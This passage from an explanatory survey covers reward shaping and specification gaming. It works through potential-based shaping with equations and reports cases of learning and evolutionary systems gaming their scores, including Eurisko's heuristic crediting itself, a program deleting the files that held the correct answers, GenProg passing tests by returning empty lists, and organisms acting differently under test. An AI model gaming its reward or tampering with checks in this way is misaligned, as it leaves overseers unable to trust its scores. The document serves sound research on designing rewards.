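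The ceiling made the difference. The vibrating robot's designers may well have made a touch worth far less than a goal, but when touches add up without limit, the robot can make up for their low value by touching the ball more often. Even with a ceiling, the small credits determine which teams survive as long as no team can score. A population of teams that were good only at chasing the ball could therefore persist for a while, though none of them could outrank a team that won.

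### Two robots that drove backwards

In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran Sarsa on board a small Lego robot. In one experiment, the robot had to follow a marked path and earned reward for staying on it. Its actions were forward, left and right, and Vamplew expected it to drive forward and follow the bends.

None of the three actions was designed to move the robot backwards, but by alternating two of them it could zigzag slowly in reverse. It learned to drive along the straight stretch at the start of the path, back up and drive along it again. The reward function registered only whether the robot was on the path, so the robot could keep earning reward this way without ever reaching a bend, where it was more likely to leave the path.

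The bicycle's fix would not work here, because penalising the robot for going back required knowing its position along the path, and its sensors were too limited for that. Vamplew instead added a reward for choosing the forward action. Shuttling back and forth still collects some of this reward, since the robot drives forward for part of each round trip, but following the path now collects more. If the robot receives 1 for each step on the path and another 1 for each forward step, and backing up takes four steps for every step forward, shuttling averages 1.2 a step. Following the path averages nearly 2 where it is straight and somewhat less in the bends.

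This is better evidence than the soccer story because the person who ran the experiment published it, the robot was a physical machine, and the fix matches the explanation of what went wrong. It is still only one small robot in a paper about teaching, but it shows that this kind of result can occur without a flawed simulator. The designer listed the robot's actions one by one, and the exploit was a combination of them.

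The vacuum cleaner case is much later and comes from a short social media post from 2018. A hobbyist connected a neural network to a household robot vacuum, wanting it to get around without hitting things. The reward encouraged speed and penalised any contact that the bumper sensors registered. The robot learned to drive in reverse, because it had no bumpers at the back.

Here the robot earned reward immediately for each backward step, without needing to repeat a loop, so neither setting the discount factor to zero, as Dorigo and Colombetti did, nor penalizing undone progress would have helped. The fault lay in the sensors. The designer wanted to prevent collisions, but the reward function counted bumper presses, which matched collisions only while the robot drove forwards. The story is plausible and the explanation simple, but the evidence is anecdotal, with no code, log or second witness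 to support it.

### Bugs to be repaired

The researchers treated these behaviours as engineering faults. Randløv and Alstrøm mentioned the circling only briefly in their account of getting a bicycle to reach its goal. Vamplew fixed the reward and went on to discuss whether Lego robots suit a classroom. Ng and colleagues called such cases well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. This was reasonable because the failures were easy to see, did no harm beyond wasted computer time or a dirty carpet, and usually had a cause that the designer could identify after seeing the behaviour.

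Researchers disagreed about the general lesson. Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes, advised designers not to use rewards to tell an agent how to do its job. An agent rewarded for subgoals, they warned, "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal". Following this advice would have prevented the circles and the vibrating. But the bicycle agent would then have received no reward for progress until it happened to ride a kilometre in the right direction, and Andre and Teller considered learning from match results alone almost impossible. Ng and colleagues tried to keep the extra rewards by working out which ones could never make it worthwhile for an agent to go round in a loop.

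## When can a reward be added without changing the best behaviour?

An added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it equals the change in a score assigned to the agent's state, so that an agent that undoes its progress loses the reward it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other kind of added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Their theorem explains why a penalty for riding away from the goal has to match the reward for riding towards it.

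### A loop that pays

Klassen illustrates the problem with a short row of states in which an agent starts four steps from a goal. Each step in either direction gives a reward of −1, except the last step onto the goal, which gives 100. To help the agent learn, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every earlier step towards the goal. Each of those steps now gives 2, and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 every time it steps forward and back.

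Klassen leaves out discounting, in which case the loop always wins because its total has no limit. With a discount factor γ, the returns are:

Going to the goal: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

Stepping forward and back forever: 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, going to the goal is worth about 103 and the loop about 51, so the bonus doesn't change the best behaviour. At γ = 0.999, going to the goal is worth about 106 and the loop about 501. The loop becomes worth more at a discount factor of roughly 0.995, which a designer comparing a bonus of 3 with a prize of 100 would be unlikely to guess.

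### Paying for changes in potential

Ng and colleagues replace the bonus with a shaping reward of this form:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, a is its action and s′ is the state it reaches. The potential, Φ, is a function that gives each state a number, which the designer may choose freely. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, compare it to potential energy in physics, which depends on where a particle is and not on how it got there. A particle that returns to its starting point therefore has the same potential energy as when it left.

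In the row of states, the designer could give the four states before the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal itself 0. The agent's first step forward then earns an extra 3γ. If it then steps back, it loses 3, but this loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 3γ in the return and cancels the gain.

The same thing happens on any path. For an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

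[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state along the way contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, multiplied by the same power of γ. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that a closed loop of L steps contributes (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), because it ends where it began. Without discounting, this is zero. With discounting, a small remainder is left unless the starting potential is zero, and the remainder is a gain if the potential is negative. But an agent that loops forever collects remainders that add up to −Φ(s₀), the same total as an agent that wanders forever without looping, so looping brings no advantage.

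| Added reward | Policy | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3 for steps forward | Go to the goal | 103 | 106 |
| Bonus of 3 for steps forward | Step forward and back forever | 51 | 501 |
| Change in potential | Go to the goal | 94 | 97 |
| Change in potential | Step forward and back forever | −100 | −1,000 |

The returns in the lower half are the same as with no added reward, because the agent starts at a potential of 0. It still receives added reward on the early steps, where this is useful, and loses the same amount on the last step, where its reward is 100 − 9 = 91.

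A suitable potential for the bicycle is minus the distance to the goal, so that riding a metre away from the goal subtracts as much reward as riding a metre closer adds. For the toy-tidying robot, the potential could be the number of toys in the box, so that taking a toy out cancels the reward for putting it in.

### The proof

The cancelling sum shows that the added reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Ng and colleagues' theorem can also be proved action by action, using the Bellman equation. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now, plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over whatever chance may do. In symbols,

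Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where R is the original reward, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Klassen's version of the proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, which changes nothing:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

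Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaped reward R + F. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the correct values for the shaped task. In each state, these values differ from the original ones by Φ(s), which is the same for every action. Therefore, the action with the highest value before shaping still has the highest value afterwards.

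The subtraction works for any policy, not only an optimal one, so a policy whose shaped return is 2 below the best also has an original return 2 below the best. This matters because real learners usually end up near the optimum, not at it. Lu and colleagues later extended the theorem to several agents learning at once. In that setting, potential-based rewards preserve the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

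### What "necessary" means here

The other half of the theorem applies only when the designer knows nothing about the original reward or how actions lead from one state to another. In that case, potential-based rewards are the only additions certain to preserve the optimal policies. Ng and colleagues write that any other change "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical description of a task's states, actions, transitions and rewards. The one exception they allow is a positive linear transformation, such as doubling every reward, which also preserves the optimal policies.

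According to Parr, for every added reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy, though that need not be the designer's environment. The bonus of 3 is not potential-based, yet it did not change the best policy at γ = 0.99. A designer who knew the prize, the distance and the discount factor could have calculated this in advance, but designers working with real robots seldom know enough to do so.

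*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that people sometimes take the theorem to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, a stronger claim than Ng and colleagues proved. Researchers who make further assumptions have found wider classes of safe rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

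### A potential is a first guess

A learner such as Sarsa or Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values, which start at some initial guess, often zero. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing that guess.

The proof compares two Q-learning programs with the same experiences. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). At the outset neither table has changed. Suppose that, up to some point, both have changed by the same amounts, written ΔQ. On the next step, from s to s′ with ordinary reward r, both programs calculate the same error in their old estimate:

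r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The shaped program gets the two potentials from its reward, and the other program gets them from its table. Since the errors are equal, the corrections are too, and the two tables keep changing by the same amounts. The programs also choose actions in the same way, as long as the choice depends only on the differences between the values in a state. This is true of always picking the action with the highest value and of the most common ways of adding randomness.

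So a potential can influence where the learner looks first, but enough experience outweighs it. A bad potential therefore cannot make the final policy worse, though it can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks with a goal to reach. If the initial values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high, and actions have no random effects, the time grows only polynomially, because the learner lowers its estimate for each place it tries and moves on to another.

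The ideal first guess for Φ(s) is the best return available from s. With that choice, the best action in every state has a shaped value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Even a learner with a discount factor of zero, such as Dorigo and Colombetti's robots, can then choose the best action from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew the best return from every state would hardly need a learning algorithm, however. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that used this property to train directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. When its estimate of the best return was too inaccurate, the team had to raise the discount factor again.

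Bahrpeyma cautions that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for learners that store their values in a table, but not necessarily for those that use neural networks, as most robots now do. In a neural network, correcting one estimate also changes many others.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem only compares a task with and without the added reward, so any mistake in the original reward remains. No choice of potential would have stopped the robot vacuum cleaner from driving backwards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows that such mistakes can be large. It compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published reward functions for which the comparison was possible, seven gave the crash the higher score. A correctly applied potential-based reward would not reverse that ranking.

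Episodes that end cause a different problem. After T steps, the discounted added rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and if the episode ends there, the first term depends on where the agent stopped. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for taking the first exit and 100 + 10γ for taking the second. For any γ above about 0.1, it therefore gets more from the first exit, even though the second is better under the original reward.

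Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in, as was done for the goal in the row of states. The same applies when a program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Giving no shaping reward on the final step does not work, because the misleading difference could instead lie one step earlier.

Even with that correction, the theorem covers only which policy is best in the end, not the agent's behaviour while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid in which a line of lava had a single gap. Their potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal. They set it to 0 in the lava because a fall ends the episode, as reaching the goal does. Halfway across, the potential based on straight-line distance is −0.5, so a fall earns an immediate 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

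Over a whole episode, the extra rewards come to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so an optimal agent avoids the lava, but an agent early in training has not yet learned to. With the wider of two fields of view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

### Rewards that change during training

Skinner raised his line on the wall as the dog improved, but the potential in the 1999 theorem stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* argues that a fixed extra reward cannot express some prior knowledge. It uses a simulated two-legged walker to test dynamic shaping, in which the extra reward depends on the learner's early experience.

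Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may change during learning without losing the guarantee. As Bahrpeyma explains, the condition is that the program uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the potential in force when it arrives at the next:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The reward then uses the same potential value when the agent leaves a state as it did when the agent arrived, so the terms cancel as before. This condition is easy to break by accident in the many modern algorithms that store old experiences and learn from them again later. If the program updates the arrival term of a stored reward with a newer potential but leaves the departure term unchanged, the terms no longer cancel. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a neural network can keep up with a reward that keeps changing.

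*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. Its potential comes from an AI model that interprets images and text, and the method keeps improving that potential throughout training. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, which was meant to convert any advice into a potential that the agent would learn during training, but other researchers later showed in theory and in experiments that it was flawed.

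### What roboticists do

Roboticists have only partly adopted the theorem. Jeon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most successful robot learning used direct shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in a good state rather than for moving to a better one. The closest available count is from self-driving research, where *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* classifies 13 of 19 published reward functions as including shaping, such as a reward for staying near the middle of the lane. The review examined eight of those 13 papers closely and found that none discussed whether the added rewards preserved the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that shaping remains effective in the field despite its theoretical drawbacks, but warns that a car rewarded for keeping to its lane may stay behind slow traffic.

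Jeon and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed. They added rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and a symmetrical posture, first directly and then as potentials, and trained each version ten times. Potentials made learning only slightly faster. Their main advantage was that performance stayed far more consistent when the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With heavily weighted direct rewards, the robot perfected its posture but ran worse. The direct version also ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the specified 0.60, while the potential-based version averaged 0.639.

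The researchers had to drop γ from the shaping reward to get these results, because training became unstable with it. The instability may have arisen because discounting can turn a reward for progress into a penalty. At γ = 0.99, a robot that improves its potential from 100 to 100.5 receives 99.495 − 100, or about −0.5. Without γ it receives 0.5, as the designer presumably intended. However, the guarantee then no longer strictly holds, because leaving out γ amounts to adding a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. At γ = 0.99 this is only 1% of the potential, but it accumulates. Parr tells students that people sometimes skip the discount, and *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, which modelled a baby learning to roll over in 2026, also omits it.

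Potentials are safe because the rewards they add cancel out, but this cancelling can also hide useful information from a learner. Schubert and colleagues describe an agent that must walk right and then grab a flag. In one practice run, it reaches the flag but fails to grab it. A potential adds reward when the agent arrives and later takes it away, so the agent's estimates at the start don't reflect that going right was a good idea. A direct reward for standing by the flag would preserve that information.

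A further experiment used simulated robots that had to push a box to a target. None of the robots learned to succeed consistently without shaping or with potential-based shaping. With a direct reward for following an approximate plan, some did so after about 300 attempts. This reward no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it does guarantee that the best policy still ends up in the right place, which is probably all the owner of a box-pushing robot cares about.

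The most controlled of the recent tests is Khabibullaev and Dandekar's. They trained agents on the lava grid and on a similar one with a wall in place of the lava, ten times for each kind of reward, and recorded how often the trained agents reached the goal:

| Added reward | Wall, wider view | Lava, wider view | Wall, narrower view | Lava, narrower view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 96% | 71% |
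| Potential from straight-line distance | 97% | 61% | 93% | 71% |
| Potential from shortest walkable path | 98% | 93% | 68% | 89% |
| Bonus for approaching, no penalty for retreating | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The unguarded bonus, the kind that sent the bicycle in circles, failed in all 20 runs, with agents going back and forth in almost every episode. The straight-line potential was safe but didn't help, because it directed agents toward the barrier instead of the gap. The shortest-path potential helped when the difficulty was finding the gap, but calculating it requires a map of the grid, which a designer may not have.

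The 68% combines seven runs that did well with three that got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward their negative potential gives at every step, even for standing still. They added a constant to the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. In theory, such a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found it had a measurable effect on learning with neural networks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used only small grids and a single learning algorithm, but their results show that a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged may still not help an agent learn it reliably.

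Results on robots are similarly mixed. *MAPL* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from preferences, reports that removing the change-in-potential form made its simulated robots learn more slowly and perform worse on four movement tasks. Adding the same form to two rival methods often made their training unstable or caused it to plateau early. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that when a robot drops an object just before succeeding at a task, its potential can suddenly collapse. It proposes adding a second potential that records which milestones the robot has already reached.

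Other roboticists avoid the question by rewarding only the final outcome. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) observes that many recent projects do this, much as Sutton and Barto recommended. Some roboticists change the best policy on purpose. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), a humanoid has to move a heavy box by rocking it from corner to corner. When rewarded only for the outcome, it learned to drag the box at a tilt or push it unsteadily. The researchers therefore rewarded the rocking itself, knowing that this altered the task, and tied the rhythm to how far the box had moved. The pattern the robot must follow stops if the box stalls and runs in reverse if the box slides back.

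## How did evolutionary programs exploit their scoring functions?

Researchers who used evolutionary programs in the 1980s and 1990s also ended up with candidates that scored highly without doing the intended task. These programs usually give each candidate a single score for a whole trial, so there is no step-by-step bonus to collect by going in circles, which is the exploit that potential-based rewards prevent.

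### Eurisko

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program for discovering useful concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from set theory to chip design. Eurisko varied its candidates, scored them and built on the best, though it was not a standard evolutionary algorithm. It gave every concept and heuristic a "worth" from 0 to 1,000, reflecting how useful the item had been so far. Heuristics could create and modify other heuristics.

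Eurisko assigned each heuristic a worth, which was supposed to measure useful discoveries. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. The researchers examined H59 and could not see why, but when they monitored it, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. Eurisko calculated worth from this list, and any heuristic could edit it.

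This was hard to repair because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard written in it. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

Eurisko also won a national tournament of the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron in 1981 and 1982. Players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and then fight each other. Starting from a fleet of 20 large ships, Eurisko varied the design and scored each version by whether it won simulated battles against other versions under the written rules. It turned the differences between winners and losers into heuristics for the next round of changes.

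Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Most opponents brought around 20 ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1.

Other features of the fleet depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. The fleet also included one ship so small and agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. If a battle went badly, the player could leave that ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect start again. Lenat pointed this out to the opponent in the final, who surrendered. The organisers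 prohibited repairs the following year, among other changes, and Eurisko won with a fast fleet that had no armour.

Most human players designed their ships by analogy with real warfare. Eurisko had no knowledge of it, and its inventor had never played the game before the tournament, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. So the program could try designs that an experienced player would have dismissed.

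Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules and no real insights into naval design, but he did not mind because the goal was to win the tournament. The fleet met that goal, so it counts as gaming only from the point of view of the organisers, who wanted a plausible model of a space battle. Lenat also looked through the results every morning, removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded good ones, and he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. H59 is a clearer case of gaming, since nobody wanted a heuristic that only added its name to other heuristics' work.

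### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that evolved simulated creatures made of rigid blocks connected by joints. Small networks of simulated neurons drove the joints, and the program evolved the bodies and networks together. In each generation, it typically kept the best fifth of 300 creatures and replaced the rest with variations on the survivors.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts, includes Sims's first attempt to evolve walking. The fitness function was the creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. A hypothetical tower 10 metres tall moves its centre 5 metres sideways when it topples, which averages half a metre per second over the trial.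 A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Each small increase in height raises the score, whereas a useful gait needs limbs and a controller that fit each other.

Sims fixed this without changing the formula. Before the trial began, the program switched off friction and the creature's muscles and let the body sink until its centre of mass stopped falling. It started measuring speed only after that, so a tall body could no longer gain speed by falling.

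For swimming, the fitness function was speed through the water, and here the fault lay in the simulated physics. The simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short steps and assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant within each step. The error is small for slow movements but grows quickly for fast ones. If a body part swings like a weight on a spring, at ω radians per second, and each step lasts h seconds, then every step multiplies its energy by

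1 + (ωh)²

With simulation steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that takes about six seconds to swing back and forth gains only 1% in energy each second, while one that swings ten times as fast multiplies its energy by 2.7 each second. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the extra energy drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

The jumpers benefited from a different bug, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its own body touched in a certain way. Sims fixed these faults too, and the creatures went on to evolve many legitimate ways of moving. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video that includes outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating", so the evidence for this kind of behaviour includes footage as well as memory.

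In work published in 2008, Peter Krčah evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, his first fitness function measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. A few produced tall towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity was high from the start.

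Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times higher than before. Each had a heavy head of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, the only block whose height counted, swung up into the air.

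Judged by score alone, this looked like a breakthrough, and Krčah saw the problem only by watching the creatures move. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If a program finds the lowest part again at every moment, a flip scores poorly, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. Under Krčah's rule, the program chose which block to measure in advance. This small difference let a pole with a heavy head score well by flipping its foot into the air.

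### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving variations of their code and scoring each one by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial by MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg's repaired version passed by returning an empty list every time.

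A sorting test might compare each number with the next and fail the program if any pair is in the wrong order. An empty list passes such a test because it has no pairs. A second test, checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input, would have caught this. People who write tests for human programmers have little reason to add it, since hardly anyone would fix a sorting program by making it discard its data. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, reported both cases in 2013.

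In an experiment published in 2010, the fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

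The deletion gave the program that made it no advantage over the rest of the population, so selection need not have favoured it. One random accident was enough, because the candidate programs had access to the files that defined success. The case resembles H59 in this respect. Protecting the files would have prevented the deletion, much as protected code stopped the heuristics from crediting themselves.

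Robert Feldt's aircraft-landing programs, published in 1998, exploited a fault in a simulator. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and brakes on the drums stop the aircraft. Feldt evolved software to control the brake pressure. The fitness function favoured stops that put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

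These programs created forces too large for the simulator to store. A counter that holds numbers up to 65,535 may return to 0 when it should reach 65,536. Similarly, an enormous force became zero, which the fitness function scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, and returning to zero is typical of integers, so the retelling has probably lost a detail. The experiment later encouraged Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs on purpose.

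### Circuits on a real chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) reports an experiment in which an evolutionary program tested every candidate circuit on a real chip rather than in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells that software can reconnect in different ways. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells. It had no clock or outside components to time the tones with, and each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, far less than one cycle of either tone.

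To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. With i for the total from one burst, the fitness function was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i for the 10 kHz bursts) |

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1%, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. With both constants set to 1, such a circuit received a small score because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, and evolution got stuck on these useless circuits. An earlier fitness function had failed because it considered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and so gave no credit for small improvements.

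After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see whether performance fell, and found that only 32 of the 100 were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly reduced the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

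The circuit did what its designer wanted, and the experiment was meant to let evolution use the physics of the silicon freely, so this was not gaming. Lehman and colleagues also classify it as a legitimate solution. But the fitness function measured performance only on one part of one chip, in one laboratory. The circuit worked across the range of about 10 °C that it had experienced during evolution, and began to make errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. To evolve a circuit that would work anywhere, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

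*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a clearer failure. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors, which conventional oscillators use for timing. Layzell's first attempts rewarded only oscillation and failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. This was effectively a shaping reward, like the soccer robot's reward for touching the ball.

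With a for the strength of the signal and f for its average frequency, the fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (lowest f / highest f) × (target − | target − f |)

where k is a constant. The second part is largest when the frequency is steady and exactly on target. Below 60 Hz a circuit earned only a.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, they found only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which the tracks on the circuit board picked up by acting as an aerial. The program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. The fitness function measured the frequency at the output, but not whether the circuit had generated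 it.

Some of the genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to an oscilloscope.

The circuit was useless as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio. They study how new senses evolve, and the circuit had evolved a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that this could hardly happen in a simulation, because a simulated world contains only the signals its programmer included.

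### Which exploits would work in the physical world?

One way to tell whether the score or the simulator was at fault is to imagine building the winning candidate and scoring it by the same rule. The score was at fault for Sims's towers, Krčah's poles and GenProg's repaired program. The towers would still fall over and the poles could still flip if someone built them with strong enough joints, and the program returns an empty list on any computer. The score was reasonable but the simulator was at fault for Sims's swimmers and Feldt's software. In real water the swimmers would get no free energy from twitching, and on a real aircraft the software would tear off the hook or do worse damage.

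Lehman and colleagues include further cases that the same test can sort:

| Task | What scored well | Would it work outside the simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Move a soft robot across the ground | A body of only a few cells, for which the simulator took long time steps; the robot sank into the ground and bounced out | No |
| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | No |
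| Design a system of lenses | A system with one lens more than 20 metres thick | Yes, but nobody would build it |
| Learn which objects are food and which are poison | Eating every other object, because food and poison always alternated | Only if they still alternated |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A move so far away that the opponent's program ran out of memory and crashed | Yes, against those opponents |

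The two kinds of fault coincided in the case of the carbon atoms, because the fitness function was itself a physical model. Physicists had tested the model carefully, but not for atoms that occupy the same place. After they corrected it, evolution produced another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

A trial on real hardware will expose a fault in the simulator, usually before anyone relies on the result, but not a fault in the score, because the candidate will go on scoring well. A circuit can also come to depend on accidental regularities in the laboratory that will be missing elsewhere, as the radio shows.

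### Collecting the stories

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions, chose 32, and made the contributors co-authors. Most of the stories are therefore firsthand, which makes them better evidence than the story of the vibrating soccer robot. Some contributors, however, were recalling work from twenty years earlier.

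"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its stories into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging (where candidates exploited flaws in software or hardware), legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Almost all the gaming is in the first two groups. In one case, simulated organisms evolved to behave differently inside a test environment than outside it.

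The collection cannot show how common gaming is, because the organisers picked the best stories from people who had one to tell. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. They base this on experience and suggest a survey to find out how often surprises occur. Victoria Krakovna's list of cases, which appeared the following month, also gives examples without counting the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

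Before 2018, researchers had mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why so few were published. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The odd results usually had nothing to do with the question under study, or hindered work on it. And papers by convention report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. Sims's 1994 account of the walking creatures, for example, mentions falling over only briefly, to explain why the program let each body settle before the trial began.

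## What did deep reinforcement learning agents do in games and simulated robots?

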